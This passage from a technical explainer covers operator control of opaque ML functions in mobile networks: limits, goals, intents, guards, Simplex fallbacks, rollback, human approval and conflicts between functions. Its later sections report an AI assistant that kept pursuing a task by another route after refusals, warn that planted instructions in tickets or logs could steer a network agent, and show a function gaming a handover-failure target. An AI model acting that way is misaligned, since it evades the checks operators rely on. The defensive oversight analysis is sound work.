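| 3 dB, taken into account | 3 dB | 3 dB | 79% full |
| 3 dB, applied afterwards | 3 dB | 0 dB | 83% full |

A function that accounts for the limit can recover some of the lost relief by using C. If other software applies the limit afterwards, the load balancer still calculates as though B's CIO were 6 dB and does not use C.

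The problem is worse for a function that learns from its results. If it chooses 6 dB but only 3 dB takes effect, it may record the result of 3 dB as the result of 6 dB. The invented figures below are changes in average download speed, in megabits per second.

| CIO chosen | CIO applied | Recorded effect | Actual effect of the chosen value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 dB | 3 dB | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 6 dB | 3 dB | +0.5 | +1.0 |
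| 8 dB | 3 dB | +0.5 | −4.0 |

In these records, 8 dB looks as safe as 3 dB. This causes no problems while the cap is in place. But if the cap works well for months and the operator then relaxes it to 8 dB for a large event, nothing in the records will keep the function from choosing a setting that filled cell B to 95% in an earlier example.

To prevent this, the function needs to learn from the value that took effect. A load balancer inside the base station may be able to read that value from the configuration. If the load balancer runs elsewhere, the operator may have to send the value back to it. The rating that an operator can return under ETSI's specification isn't enough, because it doesn't include the applied value.

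3GPP intends its range controls as limits that the function itself respects. TS 38.300 requires all automatic changes by the handover function to stay within the permitted ranges. A vendor could meet this requirement by clipping the model's output to the range inside the product, where the operator wouldn't see it. An emulation can help the operator tell whether the function takes the limit into account. If lowering the limit for B makes the function raise the CIO for C, it probably does. If C's CIO never changes, the limit may be acting only on the output.

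### Setting a goal

Unlike a range, which limits the settings a function can use, a goal limits only the results. If an operator tells the load balancer to keep cell A below 80% full, the function may still use a CIO of 8 dB. The operator gives up some control over the settings, but the function can adapt them to conditions, using 0 dB on a quiet evening and 5 dB during a match.

3GPP defines three targets for the handover function, each a percentage of failed handovers. One covers all handovers, one those within the same radio technology, and one those between technologies, such as from 5G to 4G. If the function misses its targets, the management system can adjust the targets, the ranges or the other controls. The specification lists no equivalent targets for load balancing, so an operator that relies on it alone can limit the load balancer but cannot set a target load for it.

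A function can meet even a precise target in an unwanted way. Suppose the target is an overall handover failure rate of 1.5%. This rate is the number of failures divided by the number of handovers, so the function can lower it by adding many easy handovers that nobody needs.

| Invented example | Handovers | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 20 | 2.0% |
| With 1,000 extra ping-pong handovers | 2,000 | 25 | 1.25% |

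The function has met its target, although more handovers fail than before and phones keep switching between A and B. This can happen without bad intent from the vendor, since training that rewards a lower failure rate will favour any settings that produce one. The measurements that 3GPP lists for this function count ping-pong only between 5G and other systems, so an operator would have to count ping-pong between 5G cells separately.

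The target for handovers between technologies has a similar weakness, because its definition divides the failures by all handovers. If 20 of 1,000 handovers go from 5G to 4G and half of those fail, the rate is only 1%.

Goals therefore work best together with limits. In the ping-pong example, CIO ranges that keep the sum at or below 6 dB would prevent the extra handovers. A second target, such as a maximum number of handovers per call, would also make the function less likely to cause them.

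ETSI's specification has a looser kind of goal, called a performance policy, for operators that can't name the exact metrics. An operator might state that steady service matters more than peak speed, and the producer would choose the performance indicators that fit. The requirement uses "shall", so producers must support such policies. But the result it describes is a choice of measurements, which may change how the vendor evaluates the load balancer without changing the CIO values it chooses. The operator should ask which indicators the vendor chose and test whether the function behaves differently.

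### Intents and A1 policies

Operators can also state the results they want as intents, which 3GPP specifies for mobile networks in TS 28.312. *Coordination, Trust and Orchestration of Cognitive, Open, Multi-Vendor Network Automation Functions* (Banerjee, 2023) describes a general model in which an intent contains expectations about a type of object, targets for it, and the context in which they apply. For load balancing, the objects could be cells A and B, the target a load below 80%, and the context weekday evenings. The target consists of an attribute (load), a condition (less than) and a value (80%).

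An intent can apply to several functions at once. To relieve cell A, the management system might use the load balancer, change an antenna's tilt or turn on a cell that the energy-saving function had switched off. The operator doesn't have to know which function to use, but it has less influence over which one acts. If it doesn't want antenna changes on match evenings, it has to include that constraint in the intent.

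The O-RAN Alliance, a group of operators and suppliers that specifies how radio equipment from different vendors works together, has a related mechanism in which one controller sends policies to another over an interface called A1. The controller that sends the policies is part of the operator's management system and works on timescales of a second or more. The one that receives them sits closer to the base stations and runs applications that respond within a second.

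An A1 policy names the users, services or cells it covers and states an objective or a preference. A policy for steering traffic can mark cells as required, preferred, to be avoided or forbidden for a group of users. An operator could ask the faster controller to avoid cell B for emergency services during a match. The policy would not set a CIO, and the application would still decide how to avoid the cell. "Forbidden" works much like a limit, while "avoid" lets the application decide when an exception is justified.

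The faster controller reports whether it is enforcing a policy. That report doesn't show whether the users got better service, so the operator still needs the KPI comparisons described earlier.

### Banerjee's intent interface

Banerjee built an interface through which an operator can give intents to learning functions, including one for load balancing and one for handovers. Banerjee did most of the research at Nokia and tested the interface in the company's network simulator. The interface was meant to let operators use what the functions have learned about how settings affect KPIs, because operators would find this slow and difficult to learn themselves.

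The functions propose settings to a central controller, which writes the final values to the network. The interface handles an intent in three steps:

1. It checks that the intent concerns settings or KPIs that the system manages. It rejects others, such as a request to switch a cell off.
2. It sorts the intent by whether its targets and constraints concern settings, KPIs or both.
3. It sends out instructions. A request to raise transmission power goes straight to the controller. A request to reduce load goes to the function that manages load, and the controller receives an instruction to apply what that function proposes.

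An intent can also combine a goal with a limit, such as reducing the load in cell A while keeping the CIO constant. Both the function and the controller then receive instructions.

No public collection of intents for radio networks existed, so Banerjee wrote 20. The system could execute all of them and took 0.12 milliseconds on average. The intents were in a fixed format, so the test did not cover the harder problem of interpreting ordinary language. Banerjee concluded that the design was fit for real use, but the thesis reports no KPI results for the 20 intents. The test is good evidence that the software can turn well-formed requests into instructions, but it gives little evidence that the network then does what the operator wanted. Banerjee also noted that the interface needed a way to tell the operator when it could not fulfil an intent.

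A second experiment dealt with intents whose parts require different settings. Suppose the operator asks for less load in A and more successful handovers. The load balancer may propose a CIO of 6 dB, while the handover function proposes 1 dB. Banerjee points out that neither the operator nor the interface can predict these values, because they depend on what the functions have learned and on the state of the network.

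Banerjee therefore added a preview. Before anything takes effect, the system collects and compares the functions' proposals. If they differ, it has each function score the possible values, multiplies the scores for each value, and recommends the value with the highest product.

| CIO for cell B | Load balancer's score | Handover function's score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 dB | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
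| 1 dB | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| 3 dB | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.42 |

The system would recommend 3 dB, but it shows the operator all three options with the expected load and handover success of each. The operator can pick any of them.

Banerjee tested this on 30 more handwritten intents, which contained 90 contradictions. The system found and resolved all 90, in 0.012 to 0.019 milliseconds. The test was easy, because finding a contradiction only requires comparing two proposed values, and "resolved" means that the system selected one value by the formula. Every intent contained at least one contradiction, so the test could not show whether the system raises false alarms. Banerjee does not report whether the predicted load and handover success matched what the simulated network then delivered.

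The preview is still the most useful part for an operator, because it restores some of the control the operator gives up by setting a goal instead of choosing how to reach it. The operator states what it wants, sees that one option needs a CIO of 6 dB, and can refuse it. Reviewing previews would be practical for occasional requests, but not for a load balancer that changes its settings every 15 minutes.

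### Choosing where and when the function acts

ETSI's specification recommends that operators be able to give the producer a policy for activating and deactivating an inference function. The policy combines thresholds with an ordered list of cells, areas or time windows. The function starts in the first entry and extends to the next if the policy's condition is true.

For example, an operator might list 20 clusters of cells, starting with the one around cell A, and require that fewer than 1.5% of handovers fail. This automates the staged rollout described earlier, so the load balancer expands to new clusters without anyone approving each step.

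The definition sets no minimum time for meeting the threshold before the next step, and does not specify what happens in the active clusters if the function later misses it. If the rollout takes place in July, when many commuters are on holiday, the load balancer could meet the threshold in all 20 clusters and then face its first crowded evening in all of them at once in September. An operator could avoid this by releasing the list a few clusters at a time.

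The specification also doesn't define whether a setting stays in place after the function's time window closes. If the load balancer may act only from 17:00 to 21:00 and the CIO is 3 dB at 21:00, the CIO could stay at 3 dB overnight. That would do little harm in an empty cell, but it could matter the next morning if B is the busier cell then.

### Influencing the training

Limits and goals do not change the model. An operator that wants different behaviour within the limits has to influence the training, which the vendor usually controls. ETSI's specification allows the operator to request training, set performance requirements and offer its own data. The producer may use all, some or none of that data, but it reports which data it used.

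The operator can also ask for evenly spread training data, such as equal numbers of samples from each area. This might stop busy city-centre cells from dominating a model that will also run in villages. Another option is to include or leave out extreme values. Leaving them out to clean the data could remove the match evenings. In the earlier example, cell A was 95% full on only five of the 905 evenings. A filter might discard those five, and the load balancer would then never have trained on the conditions that worry the operator most.

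For functions that learn by trial and error, the specification also recommends that an operator be able to limit which configurations the function may try, which parts of the network its experiments may affect, and how far performance may fall during training. If performance falls further, the producer decides on the fallback action.

The data type for these requirements has optional fields for the training environment, the affected area and the tolerable loss of performance, but none for the range of configurations. An operator that wants to limit experiments on live customers to values between 0 and 3 dB would therefore have to rely on the handover trigger limits or an agreement with the vendor.

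If a trained model still behaves badly, the operator can request an update and specify a deadline and a minimum improvement. If the new version doesn't improve enough, it should not go into service. But the improvement is measured by a performance score, so an operator who requests 5% better performance is not asking for the load balancer to use 6 dB less often. According to the specification, the operator also may not know what the producer did internally to fulfil the request.

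According to 3GPP's Release 18 study, correcting unwanted behaviour may require retraining or even a redesign, which returns control to the vendor. The operator can lower the CIO cap itself, but only the vendor can supply a model that detects when cell B has spare capacity.

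## Blocking, switching off and replacing a hidden function

A load balancer can make existing network problems worse even when it stays within all its limits, and the vendor may take months to deliver a retrained model. Until then, the operator can override the function by rejecting one of its actions, suspending it, or replacing it with an earlier model or a fixed rule.

| Override | Load-balancing example | What continues |
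|---|---|---|
| Reject one action | Keep B's CIO at 3 dB when the function proposes 6 dB | The function, which may propose 6 dB again 15 minutes later |
| Suspend the function | Switch load balancing off in A and B during a match | The last CIO values |
| Return to an earlier model | Reload the version that ran before Tuesday's update | Load balancing, with the older model's behaviour |
| Use a fixed rule | Raise B's CIO by 1 dB if A is over 80% full and B under half full | Load balancing that an engineer can predict |

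Rejecting an action suits an isolated mistake, and suspending the function makes sense while the cause of a problem is unknown. If cell A needs relief every evening, replacing the function is usually better, because suspending it would leave A crowded.

### What the 3GPP specification provides

Besides the activation policies described earlier, ETSI's specification recommends that an operator be able to switch an inference function on and off directly. The requirement uses "should", but the data model makes the activation status a mandatory field that the operator can write.

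The operator needs to know what this switch turns off, because one inference function may support several network functions. The data model includes a mandatory list of them. If load balancing and handover share an inference function, deactivating it stops the ML for both. The on/off control for load balancing described earlier instead stops the load balancing itself, so it might also stop a simple rule that the vendor had built in as a fallback.

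According to the specification, if a model performs badly in a live network, the operator can run the network without ML or bring back an earlier model that performed better. Neither should interrupt service. However, the requirements for this use case cover only finding the models that may be responsible and collecting performance data. To bring back an earlier model, the operator has to use the separate, mandatory ability to request that a model be loaded, because the function's list of models is read-only.

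The old model must also still exist. Registering models for later retrieval is only a recommendation, so the purchase contract should require the vendor to keep the last few working versions. The wording may have changed since version 19.3.0, because Nokia's *Use case ambiguities and descriptions* (2026), a proposed correction, lists 19.4.0 as the current version in February 2026.

Explanations of individual outputs can help the operator choose, according to ETSI. If an explanation shows that the CIO went to 6 dB because a failed counter made B look empty, the operator should repair the counter before replacing the model. However, the field for these explanations is optional, so vendors can leave them out.

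### What a deactivated function leaves behind

Switching off the load balancer stops new decisions but does not undo old ones. As with the end of a time window, the specification's clauses on deactivation contain no rule for restoring settings, so a CIO of 6 dB for cell B stays in force until a person or another function changes it.

Restoring that one number may not be enough, because nearby functions have adapted to it. Suppose that during the match the handover function lowered the CIO for moves from B back to A to −4 dB, to keep phones from switching back and forth between the cells. The hysteresis and margin are the same as in the first example.

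| Situation | CIO for B | CIO for A | A phone moves from A to B when | A phone returns to A when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the match | 0 dB | 0 dB | B is more than 3 dB stronger | A is more than 3 dB stronger |
| During the match | 6 dB | −4 dB | B is stronger, or less than 3 dB weaker | A is more than 7 dB stronger |
| After undoing only the load balancer's change | 0 dB | −4 dB | B is more than 3 dB stronger | A is more than 7 dB stronger |

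In the last row, phones that moved to B during the match stay there until A's signal is about five times as powerful as B's. Some will have a poor connection even though the load balancer is off and its own setting is back to normal. The operator should therefore save the related settings as a group before activating the function, and restore them together.

A saved group can also be out of date. If engineers have added a cell near B since it was saved, the old values may work poorly in the new layout, so it is safer to check them in an emulation after each such change. When restoring them, the operator can lower the CIO by 1 dB every few minutes to spread out the handovers that a sudden reset would cause all at once.

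### How a guard checks an action

A guard is separate software that examines each proposed action before it reaches the network. Unlike a fixed range, it can take current conditions into account. For the load balancer, it might work like this:

1. The function proposes a CIO of 6 dB for cell B.
2. The guard reads the latest load of both cells and the current CIO for moves back to A.
3. It checks that B is less than 60% full, that the measurements are less than 15 minutes old, and that the two CIOs add up to no more than 6 dB.
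4. If every check succeeds, it passes the action on. If only the sum is too high, it reduces the CIO until the sum is allowed. Otherwise it rejects the action.
5. It logs the proposed value, the applied value and the reason, and sends the applied value back to the function.

None of this requires access to the model. But rejecting an action keeps the current setting, which may be more dangerous. Suppose B is more than 60% full, its CIO is already 6 dB, and the function proposes 0 dB. Under the checks above, the guard would reject the change because B is too full, and phones would keep moving to B. The guard therefore needs a different rule for actions that reduce the load balancer's influence, for example one that allows any change towards 0 dB.

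A function may also try something else after a rejection. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners give permissions to AI assistants, one interviewee described an assistant that continued by another route after several refusals. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it still respected the intended boundary. Similarly, a load balancer that can't send phones to B may send them to C, so a guard should cover all of A's neighbours.

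### The Simplex design

A guard that rejects every action leaves cell A without load balancing. The Simplex design, from research on safety-critical control systems, keeps a replacement ready. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) describes it as an advanced controller paired with a simpler one that takes over when the system detects unsafe behaviour. A later version, the Neural Simplex Architecture, uses a neural network as the advanced controller and a formally verified controller as the simpler one.

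In load balancing, the hidden function would be the advanced controller, and the simple one could be a rule that returns B's CIO to 0 dB. A third component, the decision module, regularly checks whether the simple rule could still keep the network within its limits if it took over only at the next check. If not, the module switches to the simple rule immediately, while that rule can still succeed.

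The module has to switch before the limit is reached, because the simple rule needs time to work:

Switching threshold = limit − fastest growth in load × (time between checks + time the simple rule needs)

Suppose the operator wants B to stay below 90% full. In its records, B's load has never grown by more than 2 percentage points a minute, and phones take up to 5 minutes to leave B after the CIO returns to 0. If the module checks once a minute, the margin is 2 × (1 + 5) = 12 points, so the module switches at 78%. If the counters report only every 15 minutes, the margin is 2 × (15 + 5) = 40 points and the threshold falls to 50%. In the earlier example, B was 51% full at a CIO of only 3 dB, so the load balancer would hardly ever run with these slower counters.

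As with the abstract states described earlier, the module needs a lower threshold for switching back, such as B staying below 60% for half an hour.

The guarantee is weaker in a mobile network than in a machine that follows known physical laws. Engineers can calculate how fast an aircraft can turn, but the figure of 2 points a minute comes only from past crowds. The simple rule can also cause harm, because returning the CIO to 0 protects B by sending phones back to A, which may then be 88% full again. Belter and Głąbowski add that a network has many controllers in different places, so keeping one of them safe doesn't make their combined behaviour safe.

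### Decisions that lapse when conditions change

A check at 18:00 does not show that a setting will still be suitable at 18:40. Belter and Głąbowski propose an assurance layer, a set of software components between the automated functions and the network, that keeps checking decisions after it has accepted them. It stores each decision d as an action a, the assumptions α under which the action is acceptable, and the dependencies δ, such as equipment or other functions on which it relies. The decision remains valid at time t only while both conditions hold:

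Valid(d, t) = the network's state at t satisfies α, and the dependencies at t still match δ closely enough

For instance, if the load balancer raises B's CIO to 6 dB, the decision might depend on all of B's radio equipment being in service. If half of that equipment failed at 18:40, the decision would lapse and the layer could restore the earlier CIO. The software would not need the function's reason for choosing 6 dB.

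The paper lists four sources for the assumptions. The operator can write some as rules, and the layer can record the conditions under which the function made the decision. The layer can also learn from past results which conditions led to trouble, and explanation methods can provide further assumptions where the model allows them. When information is scarce, the layer at first treats a decision as valid only while the recorded conditions stay the same. It can relax this requirement as evidence accumulates.

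That strict starting point is awkward for load balancing, because a successful decision changes the conditions that led to it. The function chose 6 dB when A was 88% full and B 45%. Half an hour later, A was 75% full and B 63%, as intended. A layer that cancelled the decision because the loads had changed would crowd A again and restart the cycle. The operator would have to exclude changes the action is meant to cause, or set wide bounds for them.

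The layer can accept an action, modify it, delay it, reject it, or roll it back after it has taken effect. In the paper's scenario, an energy controller is about to switch off a carrier (one of the frequency bands a cell uses) when another function forecasts more traffic. The layer then reduces the carrier's power instead of switching it off, which saves some energy and keeps the capacity available. To roll back an action, the layer needs a record of the previous state and a procedure for reversing the action, or a compensating action where direct reversal is impossible.

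Belter and Głąbowski illustrate this proposed architecture with that scenario but report no trial. They leave its delay and its ability to handle large networks to future experiments, and say it is an open question whether the assumptions are complete. The idea is plausible for a load balancer that acts every 15 minutes, but there is no evidence yet of how many harmful decisions it would catch or how many good ones it would cancel.

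### How quickly an override has to work

Any check has to fit within the function's own cycle. Belter and Głąbowski require the times for deciding on, checking and applying an action to add up to no more than the length of the cycle. In O-RAN's faster controller, cycles last between 10 milliseconds and 1 second. If a function with a one-second cycle takes 400 milliseconds to decide on an action and 300 to apply it, the check can take at most 300 milliseconds. When there is no time to resolve a conflict, Belter and Głąbowski reject the lower-priority action by default.

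Correcting a harmful decision afterwards takes much longer. If the operator needs 30 minutes of counter data to detect the harm, an engineer needs 10 minutes to decide, and restoring the settings takes 5, the whole correction takes 45 minutes. Automatic detection and rollback might take 2 minutes.

| How often the function acts | Further decisions in 45 minutes | Further decisions in 2 minutes | Human approval of each action |
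|---|---|---|---|
| Every second | 2,700 | 120 | Impossible |
| Every 15 minutes | 3 | Usually none | Possible for a few cells |
| Once a day | Usually none | Usually none | Practical |

The daily function's mistakes can take longer to appear, even though it looks safest in the table. If it changes a setting at 03:00, the harm may not show until 18:00, when A fills up. Human approval gives an engineer time to consider how the change will affect that evening.

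For the 15-minute function, the number of decisions is a bigger obstacle to human review than their speed. The function makes 9,600 decisions a day across 100 pairs of cells, and reviewing them at one minute each would take 160 hours. The operator could let a guard approve routine changes and refer only proposals of 6 dB to an engineer. These made up 50 of the 1,200 decisions in the log used earlier to test the surrogate tree. At that rate, 400 decisions a day would still need review, which would take nearly seven hours.

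But 90% of those proposals came between 18:00 and 19:00, so the engineers would receive 360 in one hour, or six a minute. For this function, people can realistically approve the rules, the limits and a few unusual actions, while software handles the rest.

### When to trigger the fallback

An automatic override needs a threshold, and the choice involves a trade-off between false alarms and late intervention. Suppose a group of cells normally drops an average of 10 calls per 15 minutes, with a standard deviation of 3. A harmful setting raises the average to 16. Software checks the count every 15 minutes and suspends the load balancer if it exceeds the threshold. If the counts follow a bell curve and are independent, the results are:

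| Threshold | False alarms | Average time to detect the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 13 dropped calls | About 15 a day | 18 minutes |
| 16 dropped calls | About 2 a day | 30 minutes |
| 19 dropped calls | About one every 8 days | 95 minutes |

With the highest threshold, the harmful setting causes about 38 extra dropped calls before the software reacts, compared with 7 for the lowest. But with the lowest threshold, the software would suspend a healthy load balancer so often that operators might stop using it. As a compromise, the software could freeze the CIOs, which is easy to reverse, at 13 dropped calls, and suspend the function and restore the old settings only at 19.

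The number of rollbacks doesn't show whether the threshold is right, because it rises both when detection improves and when the proposed changes get worse. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in network and IT operations, makes this point and recommends reporting the share of harmful trial changes that trigger a rollback, the share of healthy ones that trigger one by mistake, how often rollbacks finish, and how long recovery takes. An operator can measure all four by introducing harmful settings in an emulation.

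### A fallback that no longer works

The fallback may fail if nobody has used it for years. The fixed rule in the table of overrides might date from when cell A had three neighbours. If it now has five, the rule could send every phone to a cell that has since become the busiest. An earlier ML model can have the same problem, since its training data is even older. It may also rely on a counter as input that a later software update removed or redefined.

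Staff may not notice, because the fallback has no effect while the main function works. It then takes over on the worst evening of the year, when traffic is unusual and engineers are already busy. An operator can reduce this risk in several ways:

- It can run the fallback in shadow mode all year and look for absurd outputs.
- It can make the fallback responsible for a few clusters of cells on ordinary days. The cluster test described earlier already includes days with the main function off.
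- It can rehearse a full switch, including the restoration of settings, and record how long it takes.

Rehearsals reduce performance somewhat, because the fallback is presumably worse than the function it replaces. If the ML load balancer raises download speeds by 5%, running the fallback one day a month loses about one thirtieth of that gain, which lowers average download speeds by less than 0.2%.

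### AI agents that propose network changes

Operators have also begun to use agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. These agents can read requests in ordinary language, search logs and manuals, and draft configuration changes. *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that includes several people from Nokia Bell Labs, argues that operators should separate the ability to propose a change from the authority to apply it.

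Suppose an engineer asks an agent to relieve cell A on match evenings. Under their design, the request would go through these steps:

1. The agent consults the fixture list and past loads, then drafts a change that allows a CIO of up to 6 dB from 17:00 to 21:00 on match days.
2. Separate software checks the draft's format, its permitted scope and the operator's safety rules, such as the limit on the sum of the two CIOs. If a check fails, the draft goes back to the agent with the reason.
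3. An engineer or an established authorisation process approves the change.
4. The existing management system applies it to one pair of cells first.
5. Monitoring software restores the old setting if dropped calls exceed a threshold.
6. A change record links the request, the evidence, the checks, the approval, the action and the result.

The checks have to be independent of the model, because a second language model might misread a manual in the same way as the first. Bilal and colleagues also warn that attackers can plant instructions in material the agent reads, such as tickets and log entries. An agent that followed them might propose a harmful change and describe it as routine. An agent without credentials for changing the network can't bypass the checks.

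Confucius, an agent system, had been in production for two years and served more than 60 applications when Zhang and colleagues described it. It turns requests into workflows made of existing procedures, and verifies a workflow before any step that may change the network. OSS-GPT, an experimental system, requires a person to approve any operation that creates, updates or deletes a service.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not yet support giving such agents full authority over live networks. Bilal and colleagues similarly found fairly strong evidence for agents that retrieve information or diagnose faults, but much less for those that change configurations. Both findings concern testing and safeguards more than ability. A newer model may draft better changes, but that alone doesn't show the operator could detect and reverse a bad one. According to RCR Wireless News' *The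 Agentic Network* (2026), the French operator Orange plans to extend its agents' authority gradually, having them first assist people, then recommend actions, then act within set boundaries, and finally coordinate work across the network.

### How reliably people catch bad proposals

Approval protects the network only if the approver notices mistakes. In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who had to approve an AI agent's actions one by one accepted 96 of the 238 that went beyond the task, or 40%. They may have trusted the agent too readily, which psychologists call automation bias, or not recognised that it was overstepping. Tiredness probably had little to do with it, because each of the 34 participants in that group saw only seven such actions.

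Rules written in advance worked even less well than case-by-case approval. In an analysis of the first 94 eligible participants, people's own permission rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach (95% confidence interval roughly 10 to 40 points). An operator that wants rules to replace approvals should therefore have specialists write them and test them on past changes, including known bad ones.

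Frequent approval requests make fatigue more plausible. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* sometimes approved actions repeatedly out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep working, which an observer could mistake for growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval request was uninformative, usually because it showed a command but not how it would affect the files. Some cases fell into both groups.

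More review can therefore make a network less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) shows that when reviewers tire, safety is highest when fewer than all actions are referred to them. In an invented example, 10 of the day's 400 referred CIO changes are harmful, and an exhausted engineer rejects 4 of those 10. If a guard refers only the 40 riskiest changes, including 8 of the harmful ones, an attentive engineer might reject 7 of those 8.

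This relies on the guard picking the right 40, and people disagree about what counts as risky. When reviewers in the same study labelled 125 agent actions, they agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Operators should settle such disagreements before turning one engineer's judgement into a rule.

Companies that build agents have reached similar conclusions. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, and Microsoft argued for referring only uncertain or higher-impact actions to people. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a way to do this in three stages, based on how much damage an action could cause and whether it can be undone. For an operator, the stages might be:

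- **Always block:** any change to a cell that serves a hospital
- **Approve automatically:** a CIO change of up to 1 dB between two ordinary cells
- **Ask an engineer:** everything else

The request to the engineer should show both the command and its expected effect. "Raise B's CIO from 0 to 6 dB" is more useful when followed by "B is expected to go from 45% to 63% full; reversible in 5 minutes". *Let the Agent Do It?* also suggests showing whether an action can be undone.

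Most of this evidence comes from software work, and control rooms may differ. Network engineers are better trained for their task than a typical user of an AI assistant, but they also work night shifts and handle many alarms. How automation affects their skills is harder to measure, and there seem to be no comparable figures from mobile networks. An engineer who used to set CIOs every week may next have to set them during an outage, after two years of automatic load balancing. Rehearsing the fallback can also give engineers practice. If they set the CIOs for an emulated match evening themselves, the operator can compare their results from year to year to see whether the skill is fading.

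## Several hidden functions changing the same settings

Overriding the load balancer helps only if it is causing the problem. Cell A may also perform badly because several functions are working against each other, as when the handover function lowers a CIO that the load balancer has just raised. These functions may come from different vendors. *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026) cites a figure of more than 50 companies developing apps for O-RAN's controllers, and no vendor could test its app against all the others.

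### Direct, indirect and implicit conflicts

The O-RAN Alliance distinguishes three kinds of conflict. *PACIFISTA* (Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) defines them roughly as follows. The examples are invented.

| Conflict | What happens | Load-balancing example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Two functions set the same parameter | The load balancer sets B's CIO to 6 dB and the handover function sets it to 1 dB |
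| Indirect | Two functions set different parameters, and engineers can observe how these affect each other or the same KPI | The load balancer raises B's CIO and the handover function raises the hysteresis |
| Implicit | Two functions set different parameters, and nobody can observe the link | The energy-saving function changes a setting in B, and more calls drop in A |

Direct conflicts are the easiest to find, because the configuration log shows two functions writing to the same setting, but they can still seriously degrade performance. On an emulator with one base station and six phones, Brach del Prever and colleagues ran one app that gave users of high-speed data much of the cell's capacity and another that saved energy by giving them little. The first app alone delivered a median of about 4 megabits per second. When both ran, the allocation swung back and forth and the speed fell by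 about half, yet the cell used more capacity than it did under the energy-saving app alone. Both apps drew their allocations at random around fixed averages, so apps that respond to conditions might conflict less.

Adamczyk and Kliks (2023) point out in *Conflict Mitigation Framework and Conflict Detection in O-RAN Near-RT RIC* that a direct conflict can also cause a function to misinterpret its own results. If the handover function returns the CIO to 1 dB at 18:01, the load balancer may infer at 18:15 that 6 dB has no effect on cell A.

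Indirect conflicts are harder to see. In the handover condition from the first example, a phone qualifies to move when B's signal minus A's signal exceeds the hysteresis plus the margin minus the CIO. With a hysteresis of 1 dB, a margin of 2 dB and a CIO of 6 dB, that threshold is −3 dB. If the handover function raises the hysteresis to 4 dB, the threshold rises to 0 dB, which undoes half of the load balancer's change. The logged CIO is still 6 dB, so a guard that checks only the CIOs would not detect the conflict.

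Banerjee describes a related problem, in which one function disturbs the measurements that another relies on. Suppose the load balancer raises the CIO at 18:00 and the energy-saving function powers down part of B at 18:05. At 18:15 B looks crowded, and a load balancer that learns from its results may wrongly attribute the crowding to its own CIO change.

### Giving one function priority

The simplest remedy is to decide in advance which function takes priority. Adamczyk and Kliks propose a checkpoint that every change must pass, which works without knowledge of how the functions make decisions. The operator, a standard or a learning system first groups the parameters that affect the same part of the network. For example, the CIO, the hysteresis and how long the handover condition must hold all affect the border between cells. If a new change falls into the same group as another function's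 change that is still in effect, the checkpoint reports a conflict. It can then reject the lower-priority function's change and block that function for a while.

Implicit conflicts don't fit into predefined groups, so the checkpoint can look for them only after a KPI has fallen, by searching for recent changes that might explain the drop. Newer systems try to learn from data how such changes affect KPIs. One of them, GRAPHICA, predicts all three kinds of conflict and identifies the app that causes each one, according to *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026).

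In *Detection and mitigation of indirect conflicts between xApps*, Adamczyk and Kliks (2023) simulated the conflict between load balancing and handover robustness for 200 seconds under each of three arrangements. User satisfaction here means how well users got the data rates they needed.

| Result | No coordination | Load balancer has priority | Handover function has priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average user satisfaction | 63.3% | 63.0% | 65.5% |
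| Blocked calls | 547 | 508 | 542 |
| Lost radio connections | 204 | 217 | 204 |
| Handovers | 5,630 | 5,701 | 5,415 |
| Ping-pong handovers | 3,371 | 3,476 | 3,273 |

Giving the handover function priority improved most of the figures, while giving the load balancer priority blocked the fewest calls but made the rest worse. Which function should come first depends on what the operator values. The gains were modest. Ping-pong handovers fell by only 3% and still made up about 60% of all handovers. The results show 204 lost connections both with and without coordination, although the abstract mentions a significant reduction.

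Checks of this kind also run on real equipment. For *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN*, Sinha, Dzaferagic and colleagues (2026) built a test network with one cell and five phones. One app divided the cell's capacity among three groups of users, and another guaranteed 40% of that capacity to one phone in each group. In 17 minutes, the detector logged 147 cases where a phone's guarantee exceeded its group's share and 49 where the guarantees together exceeded the cell's total capacity.

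These counts are weak evidence of how common conflicts are. Both conflicts were permanent, because no group could ever receive more than 39% of the cell and three guarantees of 40% add up to 120%. The detector counted a repeated conflict at most once every 20 seconds, which largely explains the totals. Groups used more than their configured maximum in 13% of readings in a short test and 39% in a longer one, a more useful finding for operators. The base station apparently treated the maximum as a weight rather than a strict limit, so a detector that compares only commands can be wrong about what users experience.

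*xApp-Level Conflict Mitigation in O-RAN, a Mobility Driven Energy Saving Case* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2024) instead proposes detecting conflicts with thresholds from service agreements, and simulates a conflict between handover robustness and energy saving. An operator using such thresholds could ignore conflicts that don't harm anyone.

Belter and Głąbowski, whose assurance layer tracks the assumptions behind each decision, note that most existing O-RAN methods suppress one of the conflicting actions or undo it after performance has dropped. If the load balancer proposes 6 dB and the handover function proposes 1 dB, such a method applies one value or the other, even if 3 dB would suit both fairly well.

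### A coordinator that collects preferences

To find such a compromise, Banerjee, Mwanje and Carle (2020), in *RAN Cognitive Controller*, set out to design a central coordinator for learning functions. Banerjee's thesis gives the details. No function may change a shared setting by itself. If the load balancer finds that conditions have changed, the process is:

1. The load balancer asks the coordinator to recalculate the CIO.
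2. The coordinator requests preferences from all the functions that use the CIO.
3. Each function sends a report.
4. The coordinator calculates one value and applies it to the network.

In the fuller version of the design, the report has three parts:

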